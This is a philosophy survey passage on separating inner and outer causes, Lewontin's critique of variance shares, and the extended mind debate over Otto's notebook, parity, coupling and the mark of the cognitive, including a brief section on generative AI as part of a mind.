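Holists think it is a mistake to compare inner and outer causes. They hold that a system's components make no specific contribution apart from their interactions with one another and with the environment. If so, there are no separate inner and outer contributions to compare. Continuous reciprocal causation in a particular system would be a good reason to accept holism about that system.

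The difficulty arises even without feedback. Consider a staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom, where flipping either switch turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. Suppose people set both switches at random. Knowing only the position of the top switch tells us nothing about whether the light is on, so the top switch has 0 bits of specificity. If we also know the position of the bottom switch, the top switch has 1 bit. Griffiths gives a fuller version of the formula that takes account of background causes in this way. But by the same calculation the bottom switch also has 1 bit, and the two figures cannot be shares of a total because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty about the light.

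Holists are therefore right that we can't always divide an outcome among its causes, but each cause can still have its own role. Flipping either of the two switches turns the light on or off, whatever the position of the other, and an electrician could find out which switch was broken.

Burnston and Tramacere answer the holist with cases of learning, because what people have learned still works in new situations. Their most difficult case is a study by Mante and colleagues of the frontal cortex in monkeys. The monkeys saw moving dots, some red and some green. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of movement or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking left or right. The same cells responded to both movement and colour, and colour still affected them when only movement mattered. So the brain did not simply switch between separate groups of cells for the two tasks.

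To find out how the cells could do both tasks, the researchers trained an artificial neural network to mimic the cells' activity. The network's activity could settle into two sets of states, one for each task, and the cue pushed it towards one or the other. In the states for judging movement, only evidence about movement shifted the activity towards a choice, and in the states for judging colour, only evidence about colour did.

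If the monkeys' brains work like the network, single cells may well have no fixed functions, but we can describe what the population does without referring to a particular display of dots. This is enough to compare the brain's contribution with the environment's, because that comparison needs a boundary around the brain but none within it. It would not help someone compare the contributions of individual cells.

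### Shares of variance

Another way to compare inner and outer causes is to vary both and measure what percentage of the variation in the results is associated with each. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that these percentages are not shares of causal responsibility. He was writing about genes and environments, but his argument applies to any two causes that interact. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, discuss his paper as part of a longer battle against biological determinism.

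If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to measure their contributions. It is equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. Geneticists therefore ask how much of the variation in height within a population is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin doesn't object to the arithmetic, but thinks people have mistaken the result for a measure of how much genes contribute to an individual's height.

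Suppose an engineer tests two robot controllers in two settings and gets these scores.

| | First setting | Second setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Second controller | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Average | 30 | 55 | 42.5 |

The controllers' averages are 17.5 points above and below the overall average of 42.5, and the settings' averages are 12.5 points above and below it. If these effects simply added up, the first controller would score 42.5 − 17.5 − 12.5 = 12.5 in the first setting. It actually scores 20, which is 7.5 more. The other three scores are also 7.5 above or below their predicted values. This difference is the interaction, which arises because the second controller gains 40 points from the change of setting and the first gains only 10.

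Variance is the average squared distance from the overall average, so we square these numbers. The controller contributes 306.25 (59%), the setting 156.25 (30%) and their interaction 56.25 (11%), for a total of 518.75. These percentages alone don't show that the controller is about twice as important as the setting.

Suppose the engineer replaces the second controller with one that scores 22 and 34. The same calculation now attributes 7% of the variance to the controller, 92% to the setting and 1% to the interaction. The settings have not changed, and the first controller still scores 10 points more in one than in the other. The setting's share has tripled only because the two controllers are now so similar, even though changing the setting makes less difference on average than before, 11 points instead of 25.

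Lewontin calls this kind of analysis local because its result depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population. Even when genetic differences account for all the variation in a trait, a simple change in the environment can alter the trait completely. Lewontin notes that inherited disorders of metabolism would otherwise be untreatable.

We cannot even infer from the percentages how much variation would remain if one cause stopped varying. Lewontin attributes the mistaken belief that we can to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued that differences in IQ were largely genetic. In the original table the setting accounts for 30% of the variance, but using only one setting would not reduce the variance by 30%. If the engineer keeps the first setting, the scores are 20 and 40 and the variance falls from about 519 to 100. If the engineer keeps the second, the scores are 30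 and 80 and the variance rises to 625.

The controllers from the gantry experiments that worked only by day or only at night would give a more extreme result. Suppose one scores 80 by day and 20 at night, and the other scores 20 by day and 80 at night. The two controllers have the same average, and so do day and night, so the interaction between controller and lighting accounts for all the variance. Someone who tested both controllers only by day would attribute all the variation they saw to the controllers, while someone who tested one controller by day and at night would attribute it all to the lighting.

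Real organisms can behave like this. Lewontin cites measurements by Dobzhansky and Spassky of how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. A few types did badly at all three, but most varied, and many that did better than others at one temperature did worse at another. Lewontin calls the outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment the norm of reaction, and thinks it is what geneticists really need to know.

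Lewontin allows an exception when every controller gains the same number of points from the change of setting. The engineer could then measure that gain with any one controller and expect it to hold for the others. The percentage of variance due to the setting would still depend on which controllers were compared. If one controller scores 20 and 30 in the two settings and the other scores 40 and 50, the setting accounts for 20% of the variance. If the second controller instead scores 22 and 32, the setting accounts for 96%, though each controller still gains 10 points.

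Percentages can also make an outer cause look like an inner one. Suppose employers discriminate against people with dark skin. Genes affect skin colour, so they also affect income through this discrimination. An analysis of variance would show only that income was heritable. Someone who concluded that the causes of low income were inside the people who had it would overlook the employers' discrimination.

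Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples do not clearly distinguish effects from measurable factors. The distinction matters for the robots too, because even if the setting accounts for 92% of the variance, the engineer still has to vary the light, the floor and the colour of the walls separately to find out which of them the robots were responding to.

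The engineer's figures have some use, although Lewontin thought the simple analysis of variance had none in human genetics. Someone choosing among exactly these controllers and settings can use them to tell whether the controller or the setting makes more difference to the score. The same is true when researchers vary a language model and the software around it. But the figures can't be used to predict how a third controller would do, or to divide the credit for any single score. When the second controller scores 80 in the second setting, crediting 59% of that score to the controller would be as wrong as crediting part of the wall to the mortar by volume.

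## The parity argument for the extended mind

Few people can multiply 47 by 86 in their heads, but most can do it on paper. They write down 282 and 3,760, add them and get 4,042. The paper is a cause of the right answer and helps explain how people with ordinary memories reach it. Philosophers disagree about whether the paper is also part of the thinking.

### From outside causes to outside parts

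*In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler 2010) uses multiplication on paper to distinguish three positions. Orthodox cognitive scientists hold that the brain does the thinking and the paper helps. Defenders of embedded cognition hold that the hand and the paper contribute much more, but they still regard the paper as a tool outside the thinking. Defenders of extended cognition agree that the brain and the paper do different things, but they hold that the brain, the moving hand and the paper are all parts of one thinking system. Philosophers use the term "constitution" for being part of a process, as opposed to influencing it from outside.

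*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) defines embedded cognition as the hypothesis that thinking depends very heavily, and in "hitherto unexpected ways", on things outside the organism. This is close to the definition of causal spread, so supporters of embedded cognition accept causal spread but hold that thinking happens inside the organism. Extended cognition is the stronger claim that some of the outside causes are also parts of the thinking. Since both views accept causal spread, finding more of it can't settle which is right.

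Explanatory spread can't settle whether cognition is extended either. Rupert points out that nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He also thinks that embedded cognition is preferable if the two views are otherwise equal, because it accounts for the same results while changing less of what cognitive scientists already believe. Defenders of extended cognition therefore need a further argument, and the best known is Clark and Chalmers's parity argument.

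### Three ways to rotate a shape

According to the parity principle, from *The Extended Mind*, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if we would count it as cognitive were it inside the head. Clark and Chalmers introduce the principle with three people who have to judge whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets. The first rotates the shapes mentally. The second can either do that or press a button that makes the computer rotate them. The third, in the future, can either rotate them mentally or use a neural implant that does it as fast as the computer.

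People who play Tetris can actually choose between rotating a shape in their heads and rotating it with a button. Kirsh and Maglio calculated that a 90-degree rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape fits, which makes pressing it an epistemic action.

Clark and Chalmers argue that rotating a shape with a neural implant seems as cognitive as rotating it in imagination. A computer that rotates the shape when someone presses a button does the same computation as the implant, and the obvious remaining difference is that the computer is outside the head. Treating that difference as decisive would assume that cognition happens only in the head, which is the point in dispute. They conclude that rotating the shape with the button is cognitive too.

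The argument is weakest where it counts the implant as part of the person's thinking. As Akagi (2009) notes, a stone would not become part of someone's thinking by being inside that person's head, so we need some reason other than location to count the implant. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* adds that imagining a shape is a conscious process, whereas a games console running inside someone's skull would at most cause a conscious experience of the shape. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark tries to strengthen the case by imagining a Martian born with the machinery for rotating shapes quickly. Clark thinks we would certainly call that machinery mental. This helps a little, but a critic could still say that only the Martian's experience of the rotated shape is mental and that the machinery just produces it.

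### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers's other case concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he always carries a notebook and writes down everything useful that he learns. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street.

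Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, reduces the argument from this case to two premises, about what makes something part of a mental state and about what the notebook does. It is easier to test with the assumption about Inga written out as well:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person does, wherever it happens to be.
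3. The address in the notebook plays the same role for Otto as the address in memory plays for Inga.
4. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of what that belief consists in.

If Otto had mistakenly written "51st Street", he would have walked to 51st Street, even if nothing inside his skin had been different. Clark and Chalmers think their claim goes beyond Putnam's and Burge's because a difference in the notebook changes what Otto does now, not only what his thoughts are about.

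They give four features of the notebook that make it a good candidate for part of Otto's mind:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure about past endorsement, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing, and Clark's later list leaves it out.

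Clark says the most common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and acquired a belief about the museum when he looked. He answers that we could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. We don't say this, because Inga uses her memory without having beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook in the same way. This is a good answer as long as Otto's use of the notebook is automatic. If he had to wonder which page the address was on, it would be natural to say that he was looking for something he did not yet know.

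### Whether Inga already had the belief

Someone could reject the argument by denying that Inga believed anything about the museum until she thought of it. *The Extended Mind* concedes that this may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto had the belief, but calls it extreme, since it would also rule out many beliefs we attribute to people every day.

*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* turns this option into a rival parity principle, under which part of the head is not cognitive if it works as a process that we would, without hesitation, call non-cognitive outside the head. We do not ordinarily regard a note on paper as a mental state, so the address in Inga's memory is not one either. Conscious thoughts still qualify, because we can at least make sense of consciousness outside the body. Both principles disregard the boundary of the skin, but they give opposite answers about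 Otto. The paper concludes that people will prefer Clark and Chalmers's principle only if they already think the mind might extend, so the argument begs the question.

This objection succeeds against the principle taken alone. Parity between Otto and Inga implies that either both had the belief or neither did, but it doesn't determine which. But if neither did, because stored information is never mental, then Inga stops believing that she has a sister whenever she thinks about something else. That seems harder to accept than the claim that one unusual man's notebook is part of his mind, although *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* treats the two conclusions as equally far from common sense.

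### Whether the role is what matters

The claim that a belief's role makes it a belief comes from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Functionalists usually describe what a state does by its relations to sensory inputs, behavioural outputs and other mental states. Wheeler observes that readers can take this wording to mean that the system ends at the sense organs and muscles. If we refer only to the system's inputs and outputs, wherever its edges are, a notebook could be part of the system. Wheeler calls this view extended functionalism, a name he takes from Clark.

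Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, persistent critics of extended cognition, accept that things other than neurons could in principle think. But they expect a process as distinctive as human thinking to have an equally distinctive physical basis, and they conjecture that in fact only neurons provide it. Wheeler replies with an example from evolution. Vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but the enzymes have unrelated sequences and different shapes, and they use different chemical reactions. The same distinctive job can therefore have more than one physical basis. This refutes the general expectation, but it doesn't show that human thinking ever has a basis outside the brain.

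Clark imagined Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it when an external silicon circuit takes over the missing step. The critics Adams, Aizawa and Rupert all accept that Diva's thinking would extend outside her body. They object to the case of Otto, who has to look at his notebook, whereas Diva's circuit connects directly with her brain. Chalmers argues in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* that this concession matters for what the debate is about. He therefore restates the thesis as the claim that outside things can be parts of a mind through a person's sensory and motor interaction with them.

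Chalmers thinks the strongest objection to this formulation is that the mind is whatever lies between perception and action. Otto perceives the notebook, so the notebook is outside his mind. This boundary explains better than skin and skull why people resist the claim about Otto but not the one about Diva. Chalmers replies that beliefs in a notebook can explain behaviour much as other beliefs do, and that we should give up the boundary even if this means revising our ordinary idea of the mind. It is not clear whether that similarity is a reason to revise the idea or to say that notebook entries can explain behaviour as beliefs do without being beliefs.

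Vold also tests the emphasis on roles by asking why it shouldn't apply to consciousness. Clark and Chalmers had both suggested that conscious experience may need connections that are faster and carry more information than those between the brain and anything outside it. Vold answers that light already brings information to the eye fast enough to keep experience up to date. And if speed did matter, Clark and Chalmers would have to explain why it matters for experiences and not for beliefs. Clark's explanation is that experience changes from moment to moment and a stored belief does not. That is plausible, but it means that how a state works sometimes matters as well as what it does.

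### How much like a memory a notebook has to be

Rupert's main objection is that notebooks do not work like human memory. For example, people remember pairs of words better if they make up their own connection between them, which psychologists call the generation effect. They also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and earlier learning can interfere with learning new pairs. Someone who looks up a list in a notebook finds the middle as reliably as the ends. Rupert concludes that the notebook and the memory are different kinds of thing, and that cognitive scientists have no use for a category that includes both.

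Wheeler replies that these differences are too fine-grained to matter. He imagines a person whose memory is entirely in the head but does not show the generation effect. Psychologists would find this person very interesting but would not conclude that the person had no memory. The generation effect is therefore a feature of normal human memory and not a requirement for having a memory. On Wheeler's account, memory requires the ability to store information and retrieve the right piece in the right context.

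Mark Rowlands thought this exchange ended in deadlock, because Rupert assumes a functionalism that describes mental states in finer detail than Wheeler's does. Rupert can add that a notion of memory broad enough to cover notebooks would be too vague to explain anything. Wheeler answers that psychologists would study the unusual person as a case of memory, so a broader notion must already guide their work.

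Wheeler's example involves the loss of only one effect. A notebook lacks many, and it is less clear what psychologists would say about a person who lacked them all. But the argument about Otto concerns belief, and people explained one another's actions by their beliefs long before anyone had measured a generation effect. If the explanation "because he believed that the museum was there" works equally well for Otto, how he retrieved the address seems to matter less.

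### Libraries, calculators and telephone directories

If we describe mental states loosely enough to include Otto's notebook, we may have to count far too many other things as mental states. Mark Sprevak begins with what he calls the Martian intuition, that a creature could have a mind even if its biology and the details of its psychology were unlike ours. Its pain might fade at a different rate, and it might learn at a different speed. Functionalists who want to allow for Martians must therefore leave such details out of their account of what a mind is. But on such an account, as Akagi summarises Sprevak's argument, everyone in a library believes the contents of its books, and anyone with a graphing calculator knows integral calculus. Sprevak thinks functionalism implies these absurdities, and rejects both functionalism and extended cognition.

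Clark and Chalmers's conditions would exclude the library, since its visitors do not consult most of the books or automatically endorse what they find. But the conditions are hard to justify without favouring what is in the head. Suppose a Martian were born with a large store of information that it had never consulted. If we would call that information part of its mind, parity makes it hard to exclude the library on the grounds that nobody has read the books.

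Rupert raised a similar problem with telephone directory assistance. Otto can always call it, gets any listed number easily and believes what the operator tells him. He therefore meets every condition for having beliefs about the numbers of thousands of strangers, except past endorsement. Requiring past endorsement avoids this absurd result, but Rupert thinks it undermines the case for extension. It would be arbitrary to require it for beliefs in notebooks but not for beliefs in heads. It would also privilege the conscious person inside the skin, which fits embedded cognition better than extended cognition.

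Akagi replies to Sprevak by distinguishing the claim that some thinking takes place outside the head from the claim that some beliefs do. A calculator might carry out part of a calculation, and so be part of someone's thinking, without giving that person any beliefs about calculus. This distinction makes the calculator less of a problem for the parity argument, but it defends the Tetris case better than it defends Otto's. Chalmers is willing to exclude some of the unwanted beliefs by requiring that the person endorsed them in the past, and to accept the rest as a surprising but correct result. The argument seems to work best for people very like Otto, and nobody seems to have found a principled limit on how far it extends the mind.

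### What parity compares

Much of the dispute about memory depends on what the outside process has to match. In *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, Wheeler (2011) argues that the parity principle requires us to begin with what the notebook does, imagine something in the head doing exactly that, and ask whether it would be cognitive. Critics, Wheeler argues, reverse this by beginning with the details of human memory and asking whether the notebook shares them. Wheeler elsewhere compares parity to equality before the law, which gives two citizens a right to equal treatment under the same standard without making either citizen the standard.

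We then need a standard that does not depend on location. Clark relies on our rough, everyday sense of what counts as thinking. Wheeler doubts that this sense is neutral about location. If a protester stole an architect's drawings, people would not wonder where part of the architect's mind had gone. Wheeler therefore wants a scientific account of what makes something part of a cognitive system, called a mark of the cognitive. Clark suspects that the mechanisms of thought are too varied to share such a mark, and that any account based on brains would favour brains.

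Wheeler's requirement makes the parity argument easier to defend but more dependent on a mark of the cognitive. If we had such a mark, we could check whether Otto's notebook had it. Imagining the notebook in his head would then add nothing, except perhaps a way to correct our prejudices.

### The argument from complementarity

Some defenders of extended cognition, among them John Sutton and Richard Menary, think that the parity argument puts too much emphasis on similarities between inner and outer resources. Notebooks and diagrams are useful because they do things that brains do badly. Paper keeps a long list unchanged for years, while a brain is good at recognising patterns and filling in gaps. On this view, inner and outer resources form a single system because they complement each other, so the differences Rupert lists are to be expected.

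Wheeler, in *Breaking the Waves*, accepts that inner and outer resources complement each other but denies that this shows thinking extends beyond the brain. A defender of embedded cognition can say that the brain does the thinking and benefits from a tool with different strengths, much as a hand benefits from a hammer. The argument from complementarity therefore explains why people use notebooks but leaves open whether the notebooks are parts of their minds.

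Wheeler thinks that a mark of the cognitive could fill this gap, and gives an example based on Newell and Simon's hypothesis about symbol systems. Suppose that a suitable system for combining symbols according to rules is enough for mathematical reasoning. If the symbols are the ones on paper, as Bechtel proposed, the brain and the paper together make up this system, so the paper would be part of the reasoning. Wheeler doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but uses it only to show that a theory designed for brains need not confine thinking to them, which answers Clark's suspicion.

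### Generative AI as part of a mind

Chalmers reports that the philosopher Ned Block remarked that the extended mind thesis was false when he and Clark wrote their paper in 1995, but has since become true because of smartphones. Whether online services qualify depends on the conditions for counting as part of the mind. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark judged that Google searches on a mobile device would not count, because people do not automatically endorse the results.

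The same condition oddly gives credulous chatbot users a better claim to an extended mind than careful ones, because a person who believes everything the chatbot produces may satisfy it, while a person who checks the answers does not. Requiring past endorsement would exclude both, at least when the answer is new to them. A chatbot that retrieves notes its user wrote and approved is much more like Otto's notebook.

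These conditions apply to beliefs, but people also use generative AI to draw and write. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces the term "midtended cognition" for such cases, relating it to both intention and extension, and discusses risks including creative atrophy. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend themselves with generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if a power cut makes those services unavailable. Embedded and extended cognition both imply that such people would perform worse without the services. But if the services were parts of their minds, cutting off access could also harm these people in another way, since *The Extended Mind* suggests that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

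## Causing a thought and being part of it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that arguments for the extended mind often rest on a simple mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. People commit it when they notice that an object is coupled to a thinker, meaning that the two have a close or regular causal connection, and conclude that the object is part of the thinking. Adams and Aizawa's paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

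Aizawa (2010), in *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, repeats one of their examples, a thermostat containing a strip made of two metals. The strip expands and contracts with the room's temperature, and its movement controls the air conditioning, which changes that temperature. Yet nobody would say the strip's expansion takes place partly in the room.

Richard Menary, in his introduction to a 2010 collection also called *The Extended Mind*, objects that the critics consider only one-way influence, such as a diary that prompts someone to remember an appointment. Defenders of extended cognition have two-way influence in mind. The thermostat is a good answer to this objection, because the strip and the room affect each other, but the expansion still happens only in the strip.

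Causal spread cannot answer the objection either. Adams and Aizawa, like defenders of embedded cognition, can accept every discovery about outside causes, because they dispute only the inference that whatever causes or explains something is part of it.

### A better argument from coupling

Zed Adams (not the Adams who writes with Aizawa) and Chauncey Maher doubt that anyone really makes the simple inference. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, reconstruct the main argument for the extended mind roughly as follows:

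1. Some inner item, such as a remembered map, is part of a thinking system.
2. Some outer item interacts with the rest of the system just as the inner item does.
3. So the outer item does the same job as the inner one.
4. So the outer item is part of the system too.

This argument adds a premise about function. Its conclusion also differs, because it makes Otto and the notebook parts of a larger system rather than making the notebook part of Otto. Menary compares this to an artificial neural network, in which the input units and the next layer are both part of the network, but the input units are not part of the next layer.

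Adams and Maher trace the argument to the philosopher John Haugeland, who described finding the way from Berkeley to San Jose by picking the right road, staying on it and getting off at the end. Haugeland thought the road did what a memorised map would otherwise have done, so it belonged to the system that found the way. He followed Simon in placing the boundaries between components at the points where interaction weakens. For example, the members of a university department form a single component of the university because they discuss at length whom to hire. They then send the dean a short report, a simplified exchange typical of separate components.

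The argument is not a fallacy, but its second premise is hard to establish. By Haugeland's standard, Otto's notebook looks like a separate component, because Otto gets one short line from it at a time, much as the dean gets a report. The road is a better case, since a driver responds to it continuously. But the road doesn't do everything a remembered map does, because someone can also use a remembered map to plan the journey at home.

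Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, argues that treating coupling as a guide to what is part of a mind is not a fallacy, because this is what defenders of the extended mind propose. If we stop assuming that minds end at the skin, we need another way to find their edges, and close interaction is an obvious candidate. Piredda is right that a disputed premise is not an error in logic. But she requires the coupling to be reliable, and the thinker to produce something and then take it in again, as people do when they write in order to think. She also assumes a minimal standard for what counts as cognitive.

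Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, concludes that the objection is in essence a demand for such a standard, the mark of the cognitive, which Wheeler also wanted.

### What Adams and Aizawa think cognition is

Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of someone's thinking depends on its own nature, not on what it is coupled to. As a mark of the cognitive, they propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of processes that involve non-derived content. They think minds could in principle extend beyond the brain but in fact don't.

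The content of a representation is what it represents. Content is derived if it comes from other representations or from a social convention. A white flag means surrender because people treat it that way, and they could agree to use a yellow flag instead. Non-derived content does not depend on other content or on convention, though Rowlands points out that it can still be explained, for example by the history of the state that has it. When someone sees a tree, some state of the visual system presumably represents the tree, even though nobody agreed that it should.

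Philosophers don't agree on how non-derived content arises. Piredda notes that some, including Daniel Dennett, doubt that there is a distinction between derived and non-derived content. A robot's inner states, for example, might come to mean something to the robot that its makers neither intended nor know about.

The other half of the proposal concerns the kind of process. Psychologists have found regularities in how brains work. For example, people can hold only about five to seven letters in short-term memory. Tools have no such regularities in common, because people can make them from anything and to any design. Adams and Aizawa therefore doubt that one science could cover brains together with string, DVD players and digital cameras. When Clark suggested that the processes inside the brain may be just as varied, they answered that the brain has a limited set of structures, whereas people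 could make an unlimited variety of tools.

This is a good reason to doubt that there will be a general science of brains and tools, but studying notebooks doesn't require one. A science of how people calculate on paper, for example, seems possible. Piredda also objects, much as Wheeler did to Rupert, that Adams and Aizawa treat what is typical of human cognition as a requirement for cognition.

### Otto's notebook and remembered words

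The words in Otto's notebook have derived content, because "53rd Street" refers to a street only by convention. Whether this excludes the notebook from being part of a cognitive process depends on how much non-derived content such a process needs. Adams and Aizawa at first required only some. But when Otto reads the address and sets off, many of his brain states presumably have non-derived content, so the process as a whole meets this requirement.

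In another post, Aizawa (2010) preferred a stricter condition, that whatever carries the content must itself have non-derived content. The notebook fails this condition, and causal spread doesn't change that, because the notebook's importance in guiding Otto doesn't affect how its words got their meaning.

Clark thinks a condition this strict would also exclude things inside the head. In one of his examples, someone pictures two overlapping circles to work out which members two sets share. The overlap stands for shared members only by convention, yet picturing it is surely a way of thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that drawn circles and mental images of circles may get their meanings in different ways. The image may depend on the convention only in the way that a mental image of a car depends on the invention of cars.

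They say the same about words. The written word "dog" means dog by convention, but this doesn't explain how a state in someone's head comes to have that meaning. They also give a reason to think that convention doesn't give the mental state its meaning. To give something a meaning by agreement, people have to be able to pick it out, and nobody can pick out a particular pattern of firing neurons and propose that it should mean dog.

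This is plausible for a dog's ordinary thoughts, but less clearly so for a mental image of a written word. Clark imagines Martians who can store exact images of pages of text and read them later. He thinks we would count the stored images as part of the Martians' minds even before they had read them. Such an image might represent the marks on the page without relying on convention, but those marks give a museum's address only by convention.

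Adams and Aizawa could answer that until the Martian reads the image, it remembers only what the page looked like. Someone who knows no Hungarian could likewise remember the look of a Hungarian page without knowing what it was about. This answer is consistent, but the Martian can read, and can find the museum whenever it wants by consulting the image, so it would be natural to say that it had the address in its memory. Anyone who says so accepts that part of a mind can store information in conventional signs, and needs a different reason to exclude Otto's notebook.

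Menary raises a related difficulty about concepts. To understand what a stop sign is, people have to know what others have agreed it is for. If no cognitive content came from convention, it would be hard to explain how anyone reasons about stop signs. Adams and Aizawa can reply that the convention is only part of the concept's history, as with the car, but then they need a principled way to tell when convention supplies the content and when it is only part of the history.

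Rowlands offers a different mark of the cognitive, based on theories of vision that place seeing entirely inside the head. On this account, a process is cognitive if it meets four conditions:

- It transforms structures that carry information.
- Its function is to make new information available.
- It does this by producing a representation in someone.
- It belongs to that person.

Only the representation that a cognitive process produces needs non-derived content. Rowlands's example is an official in Peru who kept records in knotted strings. The knots carry derived content, but tying and reading them could still be part of the official's remembering.

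A telescope meets the first three conditions, because it transforms information and helps to produce a representation of Saturn's rings in the person looking through it. Only the last condition can exclude the telescope while including the knots, and to apply it we need to know what makes a process belong to someone. Rowlands does not try to settle this. He argues that people who think cognition is entirely in the head have the same problem. They may, but we still don't know whether the notebook is part of Otto's thinking or just something he uses.

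### Parts that do not think by themselves

Clark, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, answers the joke about the pencil with one about a neuron. It would be just as absurd to say that a single cell in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral in front of it because it was coupled to the monkey. Yet neurons are parts of animals that think, even though no neuron thinks by itself. So the fact that a pencil doesn't think is no evidence that it can't be part of a system that does. Similarly, even if every mind must be capable of consciousness, it doesn't follow that every part of a mind must be conscious.

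Clark adds that even Adams and Aizawa must appeal to coupling. Suppose a group of cells has the right nature to be part of a mind. Its connections presumably make it part of this monkey's mind, rather than part of another's or of no mind at all.

This is a good answer to the joke, and it shows that we can't test whether something is part of a thinking system by asking whether it thinks. But it gives no reason to count the pencil as a part. Everyone agrees that the monkey's neurons are parts of what thinks, whereas the notebook's status is disputed. Clark includes the notebook because the information in it guides Otto as a belief would, so the case for extension still depends on the parity argument.

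Adams and Aizawa also claimed that, on Clark's view, a rock would become part of someone's memory if they always carried and trusted it. Aizawa later conceded that this was unfair, because Clark means only things that carry information. He compares the distinction to the one between the recipe and the oven in baking a cake. He still denies that carrying information and being reliably available are enough to make something part of a mind.

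### Whether science needs the distinction

Don Ross and James Ladyman doubt that there is a real question here. They think the distinction between causing and constituting comes from picturing the world as a container full of smaller containers, and that mature sciences such as physics and economics do without it. For example, they find the philosophers' statement that water is H<sub>2</sub>O too simple, because liquid water consists of clusters of molecules that constantly form, break up and re-form, and its familiar properties arise from this activity. If physicists don't need a sharp line between what causes a thing and what makes it up, cognitive scientists may not need one either. Ross and Ladyman would let researchers draw the boundary of a system wherever it best helps them model the case they are studying.

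Aizawa replies that when the thermostat's strip warms, it expands and the room does not, and that we should question any way of doing science that can't express this difference. He adds that neuroscientists do talk about containers, such as the tiny sacs in nerve cells that hold chemical messengers. The water example also seems to preserve some of the distinction, because the clusters include hydrogen but not the stove that heats them. Ross and Ladyman may be right that the line is not sharp, but some things can still fall clearly on one side of it.

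Their reply is also awkward for defenders of the extended mind. *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?* points out that without some distinction between causing a thought and being part of it, the claim that thinking extends into the world means only that outside things affect thinking, which nobody denies.

Kersten (2016), in a commentary on *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences*, tries to show that there is a fact about where a cognitive system ends. His example is Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players move toy vehicles about a board. A player could work out the moves mentally, but people often solve such puzzles by moving the vehicles and looking again. Kersten concludes that when they do this, the cognitive system includes the board. But the two ways to do a jigsaw differ in the same way, and defenders of embedded cognition can accept that difference without counting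 the board as part of the thinking.

Susan Hurley's reply is harder to answer, because she allows that some causes may be deeper than others but asks what justifies drawing the line at the skull. *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?* quotes her as seeing no basis "independent of explanatory success" for treating factors inside a chosen boundary as constitutive and those outside it as "merely causal". Assuming that neurons constitute perception and everything else only causes it would beg the question. If good explanations of perception need to include bodily movements and features of the surroundings, those who draw the boundary at the skull have to justify it.

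On Hurley's approach, causal spread becomes relevant evidence, at least when it brings explanatory spread with it. But it still isn't enough, because, as Rupert points out, an explanation can include things that are not parts of the system. If two friends run round a track, each continually adjusting to the other, we can't explain one runner's pace without mentioning the friend, but the friend isn't part of the runner. Hurley's approach therefore needs a rule for telling which factors in a good explanation are parts, and researchers have proposed experimental and statistical tests for this.

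*Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?* suggests a more modest claim, that the best models of perception include things outside the skull, without claiming that those things are parts of perception. This could still be an interesting discovery, but defenders of embedded cognition could accept it. *Causal versus constitutivo* (2018) finds that the two sides don't agree on the basic terms of the dispute. It concludes that the problem is undecidable as it stands and that this weakens both positions.

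### Systems that correct themselves

Many coupled systems do not think. Adams and Maher imagine Nat bungee jumping. Nat's body and the cord affect each other throughout the jump, but Nat is not thinking with the cord. The cord's stretchiness also explains why Nat bounces, so the case could involve non-trivial causal spread for someone who had thought that Nat alone produced the bouncing. We therefore can't use causal spread to distinguish Nat and the cord from Otto and his notebook.

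Adams and Maher accept that thinking requires non-derived content, and try to say what a system must do to have it. They begin with Haugeland's observation that thoughts interact in ways that fit their meanings. Someone who believes that all frogs eat insects and that Fido is a frog will probably come to believe that Fido eats insects. The same two sentences don't interact when they are written on paper. But the symbols in a calculator also change in ways that fit their meanings, and Adams and Maher don't think a calculator has non-derived content. They conclude that a system must also care about getting things right, which it shows by monitoring and correcting itself.

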